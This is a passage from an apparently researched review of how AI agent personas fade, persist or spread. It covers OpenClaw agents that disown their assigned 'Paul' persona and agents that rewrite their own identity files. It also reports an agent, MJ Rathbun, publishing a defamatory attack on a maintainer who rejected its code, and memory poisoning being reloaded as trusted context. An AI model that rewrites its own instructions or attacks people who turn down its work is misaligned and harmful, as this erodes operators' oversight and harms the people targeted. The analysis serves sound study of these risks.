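| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

Thirty-seven of the 40 unanchored sessions failed, compared with none of the 20 anchored ones. Fraile Navarro specified the experiment in advance, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

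Nearly all of the unanchored sessions failed after one heartbeat, so they are little help in judging whether heartbeats have a cumulative effect. The anchored sessions are better evidence against one, since even 15 heartbeats did no visible harm. More heartbeats did change how the unanchored agents failed. Half of them replied to the greeting with only the acknowledgment after one heartbeat, but none did after 15, when they instead explained that the message was for Paul.

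A user might not see the failed reply. The software in use at the time of the incident discarded replies that contained only the acknowledgment, so in 9 of the 37 failures the user would have said hello and received no reply.

### When conversation was enough

Agents sometimes kept the Paul persona after losing the prompt. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation that contained many details of the persona, then resumed the session without the persona prompt. None of the 20 agents treated Paul as someone else.

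This fits the idea that a model uses its context as evidence about who is speaking. A conversation in which Paul talks about himself gives plenty of evidence that the speaker is Paul, while a routine check and an acknowledgment give hardly any. But the two conditions differed in both content and source, as Fraile Navarro acknowledges, so the automation itself might also matter. Testing a dull human exchange and a heartbeat that Paul answered in a distinctive voice would help separate these explanations.

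When the harness sent the persona prompt again with the greeting, all 10 agents answered as Paul. All 10 did so again when the restored prompt no longer mentioned Discord, so that hint wasn't responsible for the recovery. In another five sessions, the same agent denied being Paul on a turn without the prompt and spoke as Paul on the next turn with it. The model needed only the omitted prompt to resume the role, so the role had evidently not worn out.

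These results don't show that an anchored persona lasts indefinitely. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran conversations of about a hundred rounds, their fictional characters faded even though the system prompt was present on every turn. They scored how well a model played its character, whereas Fraile Navarro mainly counted cases in which the agent disowned its character. An agent can avoid disowning its character while playing it more and more blandly.

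### Represented and enacted personas

Fraile Navarro distinguishes a represented persona from an enacted one. A persona is represented if the context contains information about it, and enacted if the model speaks as that persona when it says "I". The context can describe a persona in detail without the model enacting it.

The original incident seemed to end when the user contradicted the agent. In the experiments, the same correction restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Even agents that seemed to recover often hadn't become Paul again. Fraile Navarro asked them, "who am I talking to right now?" By his final count, 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 anchored agents.

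He revised the scoring for this comparison after seeing the replies, because anchored agents mentioned both names, as in "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood". One coder might count that as Paul, and another as a mixture of Paul and Claude. The final scheme counts only the identity the agent claims in the first person, not one it merely describes. An agent that introduces itself as Claude and explains that "Paul" is the bot's name therefore counts as Claude.

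The scoring scheme was changed afterward, but this probably did not create the result, since the figures were already 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 under the original scheme and its designated judge. The anchored figure did vary by coder under that scheme, with three model coders putting it anywhere from 6 to 17. Under the final scheme, all three agreed on every reply.

The name in the greeting made the problem visible. When Fraile Navarro removed "Paul" from it, none of ten unanchored agents said anything odd about their identity, but all ten called themselves Claude when he asked. They had gone back to the default assistant, the character that models also move toward in studies of their activations. A normal-sounding conversation is therefore poor evidence that an agent has kept its assigned persona.

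That finding also weakens the result from the rich human conversations. Fraile Navarro introduced the identity question in a later follow-up, so the 0 of 20 means only that no agent visibly disowned Paul. They might not all have given Paul's name if asked.

The experiments didn't test whether the agents that called themselves Claude also behaved differently, such as by giving different advice, taking different actions or pursuing different goals. They also used only one model, one persona and one software setup, and ran the heartbeats close together instead of over days. But the fault affected more than one user's machine. It was reported again three months after the incident, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it by making the harness re-send the persona on every turn.

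### Agents that edit their own description

Re-sending an identity file keeps a role stable only if the file stays the same. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file ("This file is yours to evolve") and a request to tell the user about any change. *AUGUSTUS* (2025) similarly describes an agent with functions for adding to or replacing parts of a persona description in its system instructions.

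An agent that edits its own system prompt can turn a temporary change in its behavior into a lasting instruction. Suppose an agent argues with a user and adds a line to SOUL.md about never backing down. In the next session, the argument is no longer in the context, but the line is in the system prompt and looks just like something the operator wrote. Methods that revise prompts during a task aim to improve performance, but an agent rewriting its own character may have no such goal.

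Some designers separate the two kinds of file for this reason. *SemaClaw* (2026) keeps the persona fixed for the life of the agent and lets only memory grow, because mixing them makes behavior shift unpredictably. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the identity file ends with an instruction not to modify it, though denying the agent permission to change the file would be a stronger safeguard. In *AI YOU Town* (2026), a separate process rewrites a summary of the persona every ten turns, preserving its stable traits and adding newly expressed beliefs and commitments. This should slow forgetting, but if the character has already drifted, the new summary could record the drift as part of the persona.

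How often agents rewrite themselves is uncertain. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they had to find water. Each had a fixed original profile and a copy it could edit. When an agent had gathered enough important memories, the software showed it both profiles and gave it the option to revise the copy. In the 40-step runs, only 8 of 75 agents did so. Five of the eight were in the run that required the fewest memories before a review, so how often agents revised their profiles depended partly on how often they were given the option.

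In longer runs, agents added 111 moral rules to their profiles, 27 of them about self-deception. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." These additions may not reflect growing self-knowledge, because an agent that sees an old and a new description of itself side by side may infer that it should have changed. Ng and colleagues measured edits to the profiles and did not establish that the agents then behaved differently.

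### A real agent with an unclear author

The consequences were more serious with MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that wrote code for open-source projects. In early 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python library Matplotlib, rejected one of its contributions. The agent then published an attack of about 1,100 words on him. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment.

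*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reprints the SOUL.md file that the operator shared. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contains instructions not to be an asshole and to push back if humans or other AIs try to intimidate it. Most of the file is no stranger than the instructions people give chatbots for fun, and it contains no instruction to attack anyone.

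The operator didn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added to the file. The agent may have added them, since its copy still had the template's line inviting it to update the file. But the free speech line misspells "amendment", which suggests that a person wrote at least that one. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote several lines, the agent edited some, and nobody paid much attention. He gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

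If he is right, the file is a plausible cause of the attack, though nobody has rerun the agent with a milder one. Unlike a conversation, a persona file can also carry a character from one model to another. The operator switched among models from several companies, so any character that carried over had to be in text that the harness gave to each of them. A dated record of every edit would have settled who wrote the lines, and keeping one would have taken almost no effort.

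*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) notes that most changes to agents' files are harmless, which makes the rare harmful one hard to spot. Hostile text from outside can also enter stored memory, and *ZoneClaw* (2026) warns that the harness may later reload it as trusted context.

### Restoring the file but keeping the memory

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether deleting a bad line from an agent's identity file is enough to undo its effects. The agent, which ran GPT-4.1 mini, began with a self-description that favored caution. Tallam replaced it with one that favored quick, decisive answers, let the agent save notes from conversations with users who liked speed and confidence, and then restored the original description without clearing the notes.

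GPT-4.1 judged how decisive the agent was on five tasks, such as whether to release a security patch on incomplete information. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited description and notes, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

So about two thirds of the change survived, even though the visible description was back to normal.

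The notes offer a simple explanation, since they included users' preference for fast, confident answers, and a cautious agent might reasonably try to please those users. To find out whether the edited self-description had left any trace of its own, Tallam would have needed an agent that saved notes about the same users under the original description. Either way, an operator who restores the identity file won't remove the instructions in the notes.

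A second experiment used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured how far the answers moved in meaning from the original agent's. After the original description was restored, the share of that shift that remained averaged 0.78 and 0.80, respectively. Tallam acknowledges that any change to the context might have produced these figures. A more serious problem is that the memory was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam wrote beforehand, so once the original description was back, nothing in the context came from the edited one. The experiment therefore shows that 50 short answers in memory change how a model replies, partly by making it briefer, but it can't show that an old identity persists.

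### Personas that return in new chats

Ordinary chatbot users can also bring the same persona back in a new conversation. In ChatGPT, the text describing it can be stored in custom instructions, which users write, or in memories, which the system saves from their chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that the system has much more control than the user over what enters memory. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers tried to get political views into ChatGPT's memory by discussing them, and one entry took eight prompts. Memory is therefore an awkward way to preserve a particular character deliberately.

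*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) is the largest informal collection of recurring personas. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and many of their owners believed they had "awakened" a being inside ChatGPT. The personas had different names but shared an interest in spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, and Lopez calls them Spiral Personas. Some users posted long manifestos on behalf of their personas.

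Some users credited memory, but the dates don't fit well. ChatGPT began to draw on past chats on April 10, 2025, while Lopez found that cases had already surged at the start of that month. OpenAI might have been testing the feature earlier, but Lopez doubts that it did so on a large enough scale. An update to GPT-4o on March 27 fits the timing better. The vast majority of the cases began with GPT-4o, and they became less common after OpenAI temporarily retired it in August, which suggests that this model was unusually likely to play such a character.

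People also transferred the personas manually. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit user who joked that people had become "copy and paste bots". Some users kept what Lopez calls "spores", collections of text that define one persona so that it can reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Others shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a persona of the same general kind. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced something similar about half the time.

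A persona can seem to return even when nobody has saved anything. A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* recalls summoning a character called Nova from early GPT models that had no memory between sessions. The commenter did this by asking the model to invent a persona and give it the name the model would be most likely to choose again. This is only an anecdote, but a model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities from the same prompt, so a user who starts every chat in a similar way should keep meeting similar characters.

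How much each cause contributes depends on what has returned. If a persona remembers a private joke from last month, the joke must have re-entered the conversation through memory, custom instructions or pasted text. If strangers on separate accounts meet characters obsessed with spirals, their private memories can't be the common source. The model's own tendencies, shared seeds and similar conversations are better explanations. Pasting is the best documented cause because users published so much of the text they pasted, but Lopez was looking for these cases and can't say how common they are among all users.

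A user could test a particular case by opening a new chat with memory and custom instructions turned off and asking an ordinary question about taxes. If the persona is gone, the user could paste in its description and see whether it comes back. A friend with a different account could then try the same description. If the friend gets the same persona, the pasted text and the model are enough to produce it without the first user's memory.
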